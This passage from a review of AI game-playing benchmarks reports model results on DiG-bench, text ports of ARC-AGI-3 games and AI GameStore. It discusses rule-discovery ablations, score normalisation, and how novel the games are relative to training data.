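Eight models were tested on all 70 games between May and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 won 50, Gemini 3.1 Pro (from early 2026) won 18, and the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Of the 70 games, 57 were won by at least one model. In the two hardest tiers, only 9 of the 20 games were. That number is low partly because the tiers sort the games by how difficult they are for machines.

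For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt. The players came from the researchers' own networks, universities and puzzle communities. They were encouraged to use pen and paper, and some played a single game for more than an hour. The researchers wanted only to confirm that people could win, so there is no typical human score, and "humans beat every game" describes the best result from a group of keen puzzle solvers. On levels that both people and Gemini completed, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini 46, which is about the same, but this comparison leaves out the levels that Gemini failed.

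Harnesses with coding tools made no difference in the two hardest tiers. Prime Agent, a harness that had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, did no better with Opus 5 than the basic harness. One likely reason is that DiG-bench's basic harness, unlike ARC-AGI-3's official harness, already preserves the model's reasoning and nearly always the full history. Five of Claude Fable 5's runs on games in these tiers reached a spending or time cap and counted as losses. The tests in *Schema* described earlier, which covered all 21 public games, are more recent.

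### Discovering rules and carrying them out

A player can lose because it never worked out the rules, or because it knew them and still chose bad moves. To tell these apart, Battleday and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro again with a concise description of each game's dynamics and winning condition, but no advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, up from 18.

The description of the rules turned 51 of Gemini's 52 losses into wins. In the other game, Gemini cleared seven of eight levels with the description and two without it. If poor execution had caused the losses, the description would have helped little, because Gemini still had to find the moves itself. With the description, Gemini also almost stopped using creative mode, as one would expect if it had used that mode to find out the rules.

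This is strong evidence that Gemini could follow the rules of these games but mostly failed to discover them. It doesn't show which part of discovery went wrong. The description included the winning condition, so it also removed the difficulty Opus 4.7 had in ARC-AGI-3's cd82, where the model knew what the actions did but not how to use them to reach the goal. Giving a model only the dynamics, or only the goal, would separate the effects of the two. A summary also reduces the reasoning required, because a model that found the same facts over 200 steps would still have to pick them out and put them together. And a model that already knows the rules doesn't use up steps and lives on experiments.

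The same comparison comes out differently in other games. GPT-4 recovered only about half of its lost score in Mars when Tang and colleagues told it the new rules. In the card game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI gave models the rulebook, a card database and a map from the start, then had them play 10 or 30 times and encouraged them to take notes. The models still couldn't use the rules well. They stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 and didn't improve. DiG-bench's games are evidently easy once you know how they work, so they are a good test of discovery but of little else.

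A more direct approach is to record what the agent has found out as well as its score. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) lists specific rules to discover in each game and labels them separately, because a high score doesn't prove that a player found every hidden rule. The separation is incomplete, though, since for all but the first five games the criteria for discovery also include using the rule successfully.

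### Five ARC-AGI-3 games as text

Battleday and colleagues suspected that ARC-AGI-3's grids of coloured cells made its games harder for language models than the rules alone would. They wrote five extra text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. R&D World reported that it had scored close to zero on the original benchmark at launch. Gemini took a median of 24 steps per level and people took 23, while Gemini's mean was lower (29 against 47), so the human advantage in efficiency also disappeared.

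This suggests that visual and spatial demands caused part of Gemini's difficulty with the originals. But Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that some ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are spatial by nature and can't be translated into a short string, so the ports may be easier. They call the result a "crude view". The results also combine runs in two harnesses, including one with tools for searching the history, and use the best run for each game. The launch scores came from a harness with a much poorer memory, and a short string takes up far less of that memory than a grid of 4,096 cells. Better memory could therefore explain some of the improvement.

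Changing how a game looks while keeping its rules is a cleaner test of visual difficulty. Han and colleagues did this by rendering the public ARC-AGI-3 games in 3D. With their VISTA harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.1% on the 3D version, down from 99.0% on the original, and took 20,640 actions, more than the human baseline for the original. Perception clearly matters, but by mid-2026 visual difficulty no longer kept a strong model with a good harness from scoring well.

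### AI GameStore: adapting games that people already play

DiG-bench strips a game down to its rules. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead tried to sample the games that people enjoy, with their demands on eyesight, timing and planning. Their long-term aim is to test AI on every game that people could conceivably invent for one another, a set they call the "Multiverse of Human Games".

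They built the first 100 games as follows:

1. They collected the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from the PC store Steam.
2. They filtered these by player ratings and reviews. A language model then judged which games someone could play within minutes and score with a number.
3. A language model wrote a simplified version of each selected game in JavaScript, and software checked by simulated play that it worked.
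4. The researchers played each version and described its faults in plain language, and the model fixed them. This took about half an hour per game.

All the games use the keyboard and can be paused. On each turn, a model receives screenshots, a description of the game and its own notes, and returns key presses for the next second of play. The game stays paused until the model responds. Each model gets 120 turns per game, or two minutes of game time. The 106 human participants also had two minutes per game. Each person played ten games, and about 11 people played each game.

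The games count points in different ways, so the score compares each result with that of the median person. If a model gets *r* points in a game where the median person got *m*, its normalised score is

*n* = 100 · *r* / *m*, limited to between 1 and 10,000

The overall score is the geometric mean over all games, so 100 means roughly human performance. The geometric mean keeps one very high score from dominating, but a few very low scores pull it down sharply. A model that matches the median person in half the games and makes no progress in the other half, scoring 1 on each, gets an overall score of √(100 × 1) = 10. A headline like "less than 10% of human performance" can therefore describe a model that plays many games quite well.

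| Model | Released | Ten public games | All 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2025 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | February 2026 | 12.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in VISTA | mid-2026 | 120, 149 and 140 (three runs) | – |

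The last row, from Han and colleagues in October 2026, shows a general-purpose model scoring above the median human newcomer, within a year of the models that scored below 10. The model and the harness both contributed, since the same model did substantially worse in a minimal harness. But the ten public games had been online for months, and Han and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model had trained on them. The other 90 games are private, so testing the model on them would settle this. The human players also had to act in real time, while even the 2025 models often took 20 minutes to play a two-minute game.

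### Which abilities the failures point to

Three of the researchers rated how much each game demands of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The 2025 models did best in games that mainly require visual processing, scoring 15.5. They scored 4.2 in games that mainly require working out hidden mechanics and 3.6 in those that mainly require planning. Scores were also lower in games that required more abilities at once. The models did no better in games with little time pressure, so slow reactions don't explain the gap.

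Ying and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with memory, planning and learning a world model. The evidence on learning a world model is thin, because only three of the 100 games have it as their main demand. Four have planning as their main demand, and none has memory alone. The average rating for learning hidden mechanics is 0.52, on a scale where even 1 means a very familiar environment that needs minimal trial and error. Most of AI GameStore therefore hardly tests adaptation to new rules.

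The recorded failures are of different kinds. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game doesn't allow. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. The model failed to learn from feedback, much like the clothes-guessing agent that repeated its wrong answer until time ran out. Its failures in a version of Angry Birds came from poor aim, not a hidden rule. It often fired horizontally, ignoring gravity, or away from the target.

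### Can reading replace learning?

The two collections make their games new in different ways. Battleday and colleagues invented their games from scratch and keep 49 of the 70 private. AI GameStore's code and levels are new, but its ideas come from the bestseller charts. When 25 people compared the ten public games with clips of the originals, they rated the similarity of the mechanics at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for an unrelated game. The adaptation therefore works, but it also means that a model that has read about Angry Birds already knows most of what it needs about the rules, and the description supplies much of the rest. These games don't meet the first criterion in the 2025 paper, that a novel game should differ greatly from familiar ones.

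Ying and colleagues have a remedy but haven't yet used it in their tests. Two students played 30 of the games and proposed a new twist for each, which a language model then programmed. In one, a cat that used to patrol a single platform can chase the mouse through open space, but only when it has a line of sight. Such variants take little work to make, and a small team could produce thousands of games at the present rate. Handmade games like DiG-bench's are harder to replace once models have mastered them.

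DiG-bench also draws on prior knowledge. One game uses knights and knaves, the truth-tellers and liars from a classic type of logic puzzle, and another has sliders that control the rates of reactions. This knowledge helps a player recognise what is going on, but it can also mislead. In the knights and knaves game, the knaves start telling the truth when the knights outnumber them. Battleday and colleagues also speculate that the newest models do well because they have trained on so many game-like environments that a short new game often falls somewhere between ones they have practised.

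Gemini 3.1 Pro won 51 more games when it was given the rules. This is fairly good evidence that its training data had not already taught it how those games worked, and that without the rules it needed to learn them during play. In the 18 games it won without help, it may have learned the rules by playing or guessed them from something similar. AI GameStore could run the same check in reverse by withholding its descriptions. If scores barely changed, the models would be relying on what they already knew or could see on the screen.
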